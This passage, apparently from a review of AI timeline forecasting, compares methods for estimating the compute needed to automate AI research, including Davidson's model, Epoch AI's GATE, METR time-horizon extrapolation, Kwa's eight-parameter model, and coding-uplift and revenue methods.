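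The five OOMs move the median date by about ten years. The chance by the start of 2030, interpolated between the rows, rises from about 11% to about 28%. The chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in under a year rises from about 25% to about 40%, after Davidson's adjustments to the results. When he varied the inputs one at a time, the compute requirement affected the length of this transition most, followed by the gap.

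Companies might also need less training compute if they used more compute to run the AI. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that a company able to train an AI to do all cognitive tasks could run about ten trillion copies of it, so it would have compute to spare. He thinks this trade-off could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude or more, and including it shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years.

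Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, ran Davidson's model with a much lower requirement, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a much narrower gap, two OOMs. He had used the same requirement in his 2021 year-by-year story of the near future. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, because automating 20% of tasks must still take more compute than training AI systems that cannot do them. He also doubled the return to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028.

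| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Davidson (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Kokotajlo (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 10³¹ | 10²⁷ |
| 20% | 10³² | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

A curve is easier to test than a single threshold because its early points can be checked long before AI reaches the top. GPT-4's training compute was equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At that level, Kokotajlo's curve has AI automating about 5% of cognitive tasks, and Davidson's has it automating none. In 2023, Davidson estimated from the size of the market for AI products that AI could automate less than 1%. If that estimate is right, either Kokotajlo's curve starts too early, or software for economically useful work improved more slowly than the threefold a year assumed in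 GPT-4's figure. But one early point is weak evidence about the top of the curve, where the two curves differ by more than six orders of magnitude in compute.

### GATE

Epoch AI put a similar curve inside a model of the world economy in *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. The automated share f rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

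Here f₀ is the share of tasks that computers have already automated when the simulation begins, in 2025. Epoch AI sets it at 10%, based partly on spending on computer chips, so the percentages are not directly comparable with Davidson's. T is the compute required to automate all tasks. Its default is 10^36.5, or about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and users can choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. C₀ is the amount of compute at which AI starts to automate tasks beyond the initial 10%.

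Epoch AI sets the gap between C₀ and T as a fraction of the distance, in OOMs, from the largest training run to T. In the model, the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.8 OOMs below T. The default fraction of 0.55 gives a gap of about 5.9 OOMs, so C₀ is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. AI can then automate 20% of tasks at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and 50% at about 2 × 10³³ FLOP.

These figures use a different base year from Davidson's. Epoch AI takes T from Cotra, who estimated it for 2020 algorithms, but sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025. If software improved threefold a year in between, a requirement of 3 × 10³⁶ with 2020 algorithms would be about 10³⁴ with 2025 algorithms. Using the old number with the new base year would then make the requirement about 240 times as high as Cotra's estimate implies.

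The C in the formula also gives credit for computation at the time of use:

C = training compute × (runtime multiplier)^(1/m)

The default value of m is 2, so using 100 times as much runtime compute is equivalent to using ten times as much training compute. Runtime compute can be increased by a factor of up to 10⁵, which is equivalent to about 300 times as much training compute. A training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP would therefore be enough for every task, though the hardest tasks would then take a very large amount of compute to run.

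With its median settings, GATE reaches full automation in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That is about nine years before Davidson's median, even though GATE's requirement is stricter. The date is earlier because GATE assumes far more investment than is actually happening. It simulates an all-knowing planner who chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over the long run, and this planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) discusses how far this is from real investment, and calls the resulting economic growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

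Epoch AI does not present the date as a forecast. Its guide to the model says the published outputs are conditional on the assumptions, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thought it modeled how AI revenue pays for new chip factories better than earlier models did. This part of the model helps estimate how much compute companies could buy, but the estimate of how much they need is still Cotra's.

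### A borrowed requirement

Both models take their compute requirement from the biological anchors, so the similarity between 10³⁶ and 10^36.5 is not evidence that either is right. A critic who rejects Cotra's reasoning can use 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰ instead, and the equations work equally well.

Davidson's best reply is that the compute needed for full automation may not matter much. Even if full automation takes an enormous training run, AI that noticeably speeds up research might take a far smaller one, and the faster progress would soon make full automation possible. He concludes that AI would probably fall short of full automation by 2060 only if full automation required a lot of compute and noticeably speeding up research required not much less.

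This is a good argument about 2060 but a weaker one about 2030, because the lower points of the curve are calculated down from the top. If T is 1,000 times too high and the gap is right, the compute for 20% of tasks is also 1,000 times too high. The formula also links the estimates for unrelated tasks. If new evidence showed that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP, while 20% of tasks still need 10³², the gap would widen to seven OOMs. The compute for 5% of tasks would then fall from 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, only because the estimate for the hardest tasks rose. In Davidson's simulation, a surge of investment begins when AI can automate 6% of tasks, and this change brings it forward by more than two years.

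Existing AI systems constrain the curve a little. Davidson discarded simulation settings that implied AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. In those cases he redrew the other inputs but kept the compute requirement, because Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements for the same reason. This evidence rules out curves on which automation starts at too little compute, but it can't show how much compute full automation would take.

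Both models also assume that present methods would be enough at some scale. Davidson defends the related assumption that progress is continuous. He finds the arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing and gives about a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress near human level. But continuous progress can still depend on new methods. *GATE* lists as a limitation that its single measure of effective compute does not distinguish improvements that reduce the compute a task needs from those that make the task possible.

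Epoch AI has since suggested that most software progress might come from better data. If so, the phrase "10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms" is hard to interpret, because more compute may not make up for poor data. Davidson acknowledges that, because his model leaves out data, progress could be slower or faster than he estimates.

Work cited by Epoch AI suggests that delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10⁴ times its 2025 level. With that software, a run of 10³¹ FLOP would have 10³⁵ effective FLOP, and maximum computation at the time of use would raise this to about 3 × 10³⁷, well above the requirement. With the same adjustments, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would reach about 3 × 10³⁴, enough for roughly 70% of tasks on GATE's curve. If the requirement were as low as Kokotajlo's, neither limit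 would matter.

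## Estimates extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can complete

By 2025, AI systems could do real programming tasks, and METR had measured how long the same tasks take people. These results help show how close current systems are to doing a company's work, which comparisons with the brain and with text prediction do not. The AI Futures Project considered them better evidence about the compute requirement than any comparison with the brain. Its December 2025 model extrapolates the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to the point where AI could replace a company's coders, and estimates how much effective compute that would take.

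### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures length as the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter. GPT-4 has a horizon of about four minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer four minutes.

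Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at such a number. Until mid-2026 its test had 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes. Software engineers made about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempted the tasks several times without help, and a program scored the results. METR fitted a curve to each AI's successes and failures:

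ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task of length t, α reflects its ability, and β sets how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. On a curve with that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 2.4 hours and about 35% of those that take 24 hours.

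From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year by the start of 2026, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

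Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is seven and a half doublings from the four-minute horizon of GPT-4, which was released about three years earlier. Another seven and a half doublings would bring the horizon to slightly more than a 2,000-hour work-year.

### From the trend to a compute requirement

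The simplest forecast extends the trend over calendar time until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project extends it over effective compute instead, because a company's compute and research staff can't grow at their current rates forever, and help from AI could make research faster. If companies buy chips more slowly, the horizon takes longer to double, but each doubling still takes the same amount of effective compute.

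To convert one trend into the other, the group simulates how effective compute would grow if only people did the research. The simulation gives a level of effective compute for each release date, and therefore for each horizon. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold in a year when the horizon doubled twice, each doubling would take half an order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. The group then chooses the horizon that marks an Automated Coder and extends the trend to that horizon. The effective compute at that point is its estimate of R for this milestone.

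In a reply to comments on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of its developers explained that the model uses the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. That requirement could have come from the biological anchors instead, and the rest of the model would have worked the same way. The model also includes an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The developers set the curve to reach 100% at the Automated Coder's requirement and adjust its slope to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coders today. A higher requirement stretches the curve, so AI also contributes less to research before reaching that requirement.

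### How much each doubling costs

Each doubling of the horizon may take more or less compute than the one before. The group represents this with a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, which METR researchers have called the doubling-difficulty growth factor. If the present doubling costs c OOMs and each later one costs d times as much as the one before it, n doublings cost

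c × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is exactly 1, the cost is simply c × n.

Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and that the best current model has a horizon of 12 hours. The horizon must then grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last (d = 0.9), the 7.4 doublings are equivalent to 5.4 doublings at the current difficulty. If each is 10% harder (d = 1.1), they are equivalent to 10.2. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

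| Horizon that marks an Automated Coder | Cost if all doublings cost the same | Cost if each is 10% cheaper | Cost if each is 10% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | 7.8 | 29 |

These estimates start from a time horizon of 12 hours and measure compute in units of what one doubling of the horizon takes today. If each doubling takes 10% less compute than the last, the total can never exceed ten units, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute. Requiring a horizon of 125 years rather than one year then makes little difference to the total. If each doubling takes 10% more compute than the last, the same change nearly triples the total.

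The example uses horizons at 50% success. The AI Futures Project uses horizons at 80% success, and starting from 2.4 hours instead of 12 adds 2.3 doublings.

Small changes to d have large effects on the forecasts. Changing d alone can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and values above 1, which the model also allows, can delay it indefinitely. Setting d to 0.99 and leaving the website's other starting values unchanged gives January 2040. Kokotajlo's own settings give 2029. Making every doubling equally difficult moves his date to 2034, or to 2030 if he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months. The current doubling time can therefore affect the forecast as much as d does.

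Kokotajlo has a theoretical reason for expecting d to be below 1. He interprets a horizon of X to mean that a company should use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and hire a person for much longer ones. He expects that some AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. That AI's horizon would be infinite, which a trend can't reach if every doubling is equally hard.

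This is a sound argument about the end of the curve, but it doesn't show where the bend begins. Kokotajlo accepts that the change could also come as a sudden jump. An Automated Coder doesn't need an infinite horizon, so a company could build one while the trend was still straight. He also doesn't take the faster growth since 2024 as a sign that the bend has begun. Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones where nobody expects infinite scores, and he thinks the more likely cause is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (RL).

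### How closely the horizon follows compute

The method assumes that effective compute determines the horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a theoretical model of this link and a small test of it. In the notation used for effective compute earlier, their first equation is

Y = F(C × S)

where Y is the horizon, C is training compute, S is software efficiency and F is an unknown function. Their second equation describes how software improves:

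dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × X^λ

X is the compute that a company uses for experiments, λ is the return to it, and a positive β (unrelated to the β in METR's curve) means that ideas become harder to find. If X grows at a steady rate, S eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues add two observations. The horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the compute that companies spent on research and training. Both can be true only if F is a power law, in which case

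Y ∝ (C × S)^γ

with a constant γ. Every doubling of the horizon then costs the same number of OOMs, which is the case d = 1. It also follows that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves as well.

To test the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same training methods, so S stays fixed. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For the Llama models they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

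The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had too little data for its number of weights. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the DeepMind scaling formula that the Direct Approach also uses. They replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would have reached the same pretraining loss, which raised the share of variation explained to 95%. They still don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from two families and some of the flattening may be real. If some of it is real, γ falls as models grow and d is above 1. The test is also weak evidence about today's best models, which get much more of their ability from RL than Llama 3.1 did.

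Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much effective compute must grow for the horizon to double. They estimate that software efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, which doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these made effective compute grow about 11.5-fold, or 1.06 OOMs, a year, so each doubling took about 0.6 OOMs. If effective compute still grows at that rate while the horizon doubles every four months, a doubling now takes only about 0.35 OOMs. The next table shows what going from 12 hours to a work-year would take in each case.

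| | Present doubling costs 0.35 OOMs | Present doubling costs 0.6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% cheaper | 1.9 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |
| All doublings cost the same | 2.6 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs |
| Each doubling 10% dearer | 3.6 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs |

The estimates range from about 80 times to about a million times the effective compute of the 12-hour model. Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, but if that model took 10²⁶ FLOP, to use a round figure, the requirement would be between 8 × 10²⁷ and 10³² FLOP with early-2026 algorithms. Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With 2026 algorithms, it becomes 4 × 10³¹ FLOP if software improved threefold a year, or 6 × 10²⁹ if it improved sixfold. The lower part of the horizon method's range is well below both figures, as one would expect, since automating AI research is an easier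 milestone than transformative AI.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* makes a cruder estimate by plotting METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Models trained with ten times the compute could do tasks about five times as long, though the fit was loose, with training compute explaining 73% of the variation. For the four GPT models with data, the fit was tighter and the factor was 3.2. The fivefold gain comes from better software as well as more compute, because the newer models had both. Qwen2 72B, for instance, took about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

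The post extends this line to a horizon of about two and a half months at 10³¹ FLOP. Two and a half months of round-the-clock time is about 1,800 hours, close to a work-year. The 10³¹ FLOP is physical training compute, and the extrapolation depends on software continuing to improve alongside it, so the figure can't be used as R. It also depends on the mix of training methods. A commenter noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie above the line through the older GPT models, and that both had much more RL than those models.

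Whitfill and colleagues used their equations mainly to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, the 50% horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is greater for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

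These delays change when a company can meet the requirement, but not its size. They also depend on the assumption that only experiments, never labour, limit software progress. Under that assumption, AI that did the work of thousands of researchers would not speed up progress, whereas in the AI Futures Model it does. Horizons have also grown faster than the trend that the forecast starts from.

### Which horizon is long enough

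Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so the time horizon an AI would need to qualify as one is a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The developers' estimates included 3 years and 125 years. Kwa, who led METR's original work on time horizons, called both "complete overkill" for automating so much coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck.

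Kwa also doubts that a horizon of several years has a clear meaning. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with as much guidance from a manager as a person gets, or with less. METR's tasks can't show which is true, because each is self-contained, with no manager or colleagues. Real projects of that length involve many people and much unwritten knowledge.

Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long and said this was a large part of why he had chosen a lower value. Another reply defended high values, arguing that benchmark tasks leave out the unwritten knowledge that real work depends on, so an AI may need a very long horizon on them before it can do ordinary work in a company. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on messier tasks, which supports requiring a longer horizon, but the finding doesn't show whether it should be two times longer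 or a hundred.

A required horizon of 125 years is 5.4 doublings longer than one of 3 years. If every doubling takes the same increase in compute, between 0.35 and 0.6 OOMs, the disagreement over these two horizons amounts to about two to three OOMs of compute. The group can't reduce this uncertainty by measuring horizons more carefully, because it concerns how performance on a test relates to performance on a job. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate coding uplift, which the group later added as a second way to estimate the requirement.

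### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

A straight line on METR's chart assumes that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as much progress as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by letting a task's difficulty for AI be any increasing function of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Below 2 minutes and above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time.

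Doublings were therefore unusually easy during part of the early trend, which is a reason to give more weight to growth in task length beyond 30 minutes. In that range, the data agree fairly well with METR's assumption that each doubling is an equal step. But the longest tasks in the data took people hours, and the forecast depends on the curve for tasks that take months or years.

Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does, so none can show whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. If he is right, a different but equally reasonable scale would give a different d. The method can match past horizons with past levels of compute without equal units, but it needs them to extrapolate, because the only support for assuming that the next seven doublings will resemble the last seven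 is the pattern on this scale.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it doesn't know how the trend will continue, so it runs thousands of simulations with values of d drawn from a range. The uncertainty about the shape therefore produces a wide spread of requirements. This is better than a single guess, although choosing the range also takes judgement.

### Measuring tasks that take weeks

Creating longer tasks and paying people to do them costs more. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original trend mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model can do nearly all of them, small differences in its results change its estimated horizon a lot. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, nearly half the number of doublings between 12 hours and a work-year.

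*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) studies errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This equals 1.2 doublings, or at most about 0.7 OOMs, much less than the effect of d.

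METR may have given its longer tasks to better engineers, as Kokotajlo also suspects, but the published data don't allow a test of this. If it did, the times recorded for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy tasks, because an average engineer would need longer. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

The measurements are also weakest for work that employers need done very reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that measuring 99% horizons would take many more tasks. If 2% of the tasks in a test are broken, the test can't measure 99% reliability. Some coding work, such as changes to software that must not fail, needs that level of reliability unless people check the result.

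In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027. But in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new test includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one.

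Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute, but it had not appeared by the time of Faisal's report. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would be able to complete 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

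Going from a 40-hour horizon to a work-year takes 5.6 doublings. These would require as much growth in training compute as 4.5 doublings do now if each required 10% less than the last, and as much as 7.1 if each required 10% more. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work-year in about 20 months. It would reach one month, which Whitfill and colleagues expected in 2029 at the earliest, in about seven months.

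The update also includes work that is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in programming and mathematics, and most of METR's earlier tasks were of that kind.

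Some of a coder's work involves decisions that no test can check, which is a reason to expect a longer time-horizon threshold for the Automated Coder. This matters more for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste. The AI Futures Model uses separate guesses for how much taste an AI will have when it becomes an Automated Coder and how fast that taste improves with effective compute, rather than deriving taste from the time horizon.

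## Estimates based on how much AI already speeds up research

Engineers at AI companies already use AI for much of their work, so forecasters can ask how much it speeds them up. This measures AI's effect on real work, whereas a time horizon measures performance on test tasks. To estimate the compute needed to automate AI research, a forecaster needs today's speed-up, the rate at which it grows with effective compute, and the speed-up that would mark that milestone. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first two numbers.

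### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The model that Kwa published at METR in February 2026 is a simplified AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa left out the time horizon and modeled the automation share f directly:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI. E_half, which Kwa writes as E_hac, is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks. The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly the share responds to more effective compute. The same equation is easier to read in terms of odds:

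f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E_half)^v

The share is 50% when effective compute equals E_half. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa estimates that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so that factor is between 4.5 and 67.

He chose the logistic curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. He also expects that once AI does more than half the work, each further gain in ability will automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

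A second equation describes how software improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers. As in Davidson's model, they work only on tasks that AI can't do, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies the effective staff by 1 / (1 − f). The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to compute, and β again measures how fast ideas become harder to find. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With these values, 99% automation would multiply the effective staff by 100 but make software research only about 2.6 times as fast as with no AI.

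Kwa took his parameter values from other models and from asking around, and he calls them educated guesses. He assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was then improving fivefold a year, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

### The compute needed to reach 99%

Dividing the odds at 99% by the odds today gives the factor by which effective compute must grow:

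multiple = exp((4.6 − logit f) / v)

Here logit f is ln(f / (1 − f)), which is 4.6 when f is 99%. Multiplied together, Kwa's growth rates give 13-fold growth a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

| Share in January 2026 | 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Time at 1.1 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1,000-fold (3.0 OOMs) | 2.7 years |
| 40% | 2.85 | 1.5 million-fold (6.2 OOMs) | 5.6 years |
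| 25% | 4.2 | 24 billion-fold (10.4 OOMs) | 9.3 years |

The middle row gives a date in mid-2031, and the median of Kwa's simulations is 2032. The simulations are slower mainly because growth falls below 1.1 OOMs a year. With middle values for α, ζ and β, the growth in staff and compute that Kwa assumes up to 2029 would sustain only about a 3.4-fold yearly gain in software efficiency, less than the fivefold gain he starts from. After 2029, staff grows by 10% a year instead of doubling, and compute growth slows too. AI's help with research makes up for part of the slowdown.

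If training the best model of January 2026 took 10²⁶ FLOP, the round figure used for the time-horizon estimates, the requirement would be about 10²⁹, 10³² or 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP with January 2026 algorithms. The last figure is hard to believe because it far exceeds Davidson's median estimate for automating *every* cognitive task in the economy. That estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 10³³ with 2026 algorithms if software improved threefold a year. Kwa's simulations rarely produce a requirement as high as 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP because he draws each parameter independently from a distribution that favours middle values.

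Almost half of the 6.2 OOMs in the middle row are needed to go from 90% to 99%. On a logistic curve, that step takes slightly more OOMs of compute than going from 50% to 90%, and going on to 99.9% would take about as many again. If AI research counted as automated at 95%, the estimate would fall to 4.2 OOMs.

We can roughly check v using two values of the share that Kwa uses in defending his approach: at most 20% at the start of 2025 and about 37.5% a year later. With those values, the logit rose by at least 0.88 in a year. If effective compute grew 13-fold in that time, 1/v is at most about 2.9, which is close to the middle of his range. Both shares are guesses, however, so the check is no more reliable than they are. Kwa doesn't think he can test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

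In his sensitivity analysis, v and β matter most. The median date moves past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The split between labour and compute has little effect on the date, since both grow quickly.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, kept the time horizon in its model and added coding uplift beside it in August 2026. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* presents a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, the Automated Coder would take about 2 OOMs more than the best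 model of August 2026.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Months to an Automated Coder | OOMs of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | 2.0 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | 1.4 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | 3.0 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | 4.1 |

The choice of uplift threshold matters little. The full AI Futures Model produces a median of 32, and the group uses 20 in the simple version because the full model ignores that companies can also use AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than how people work. Choosing 20 instead of 32 changes the estimate by 0.3 OOMs, whereas the disagreement over which time horizon is long enough changed it by two to three. The present uplift matters much more than the threshold, especially if it is close to 1.

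The full model's curve for the share of coding tasks that AI automates was already fitted to today's uplift. The group now also enters the growth rate of uplift, which determines the rest of the curve, including the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. That amount is the compute requirement. Unlike Kwa's curve, this one would level off above 100%, so AI can do every coding task at a finite amount of compute. Uplift minus one therefore grows faster than exponentially as AI approaches the Automated Coder level.

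Far from that point, the two models have the same shape. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so uplift minus one equals the odds f / (1 − f), which grow as a fixed power of effective compute. A doubling time of 5 months at 1.1 OOMs a year corresponds to 1/v of about 1.5, the fast end of Kwa's range. An uplift of 20 corresponds to a share of 95%. The gap between Kwa's 6.2 OOMs and the uplift method's 2.0 then breaks down as follows:

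- Starting from a share of 50% instead of 40% saves 0.5 OOMs. Most of this is a difference of date, because Kwa's middle values imply an uplift of about 2.1 by August 2026.
- Stopping at 95% instead of 99% saves 2.0 OOMs.
- The steeper slope saves 1.7 OOMs.

Kwa's 99% also covers research tasks other than coding, and the uplift method gives no estimate of the extra compute they would take.

### Revenue

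The group's other new method measures ability by revenue. It fits an exponential curve that relates the annual revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the index rises by roughly 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it reaches the Automated Coder, and find the index score and effective compute that correspond to that revenue.

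Revenue can be tracked from public information, but it depends on more than how capable a company's AI is. It also depends on how many chips the company sets aside for customers and how much profit it makes on each. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* attributes the recent acceleration in revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. The forecasters also expect a slowdown. They assume growth of five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

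All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three. The group admits that its members may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, and one member had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with one another, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements.

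### Measuring today's uplift

The best way to measure uplift is an experiment. METR ran its first in 2025, with 16 experienced developers doing 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR ran a second experiment with newer tools and got a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR (2026) considers this result unreliable, and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not tell how many hours each task had taken. These problems will probably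 grow as the tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them. Kokotajlo uses 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

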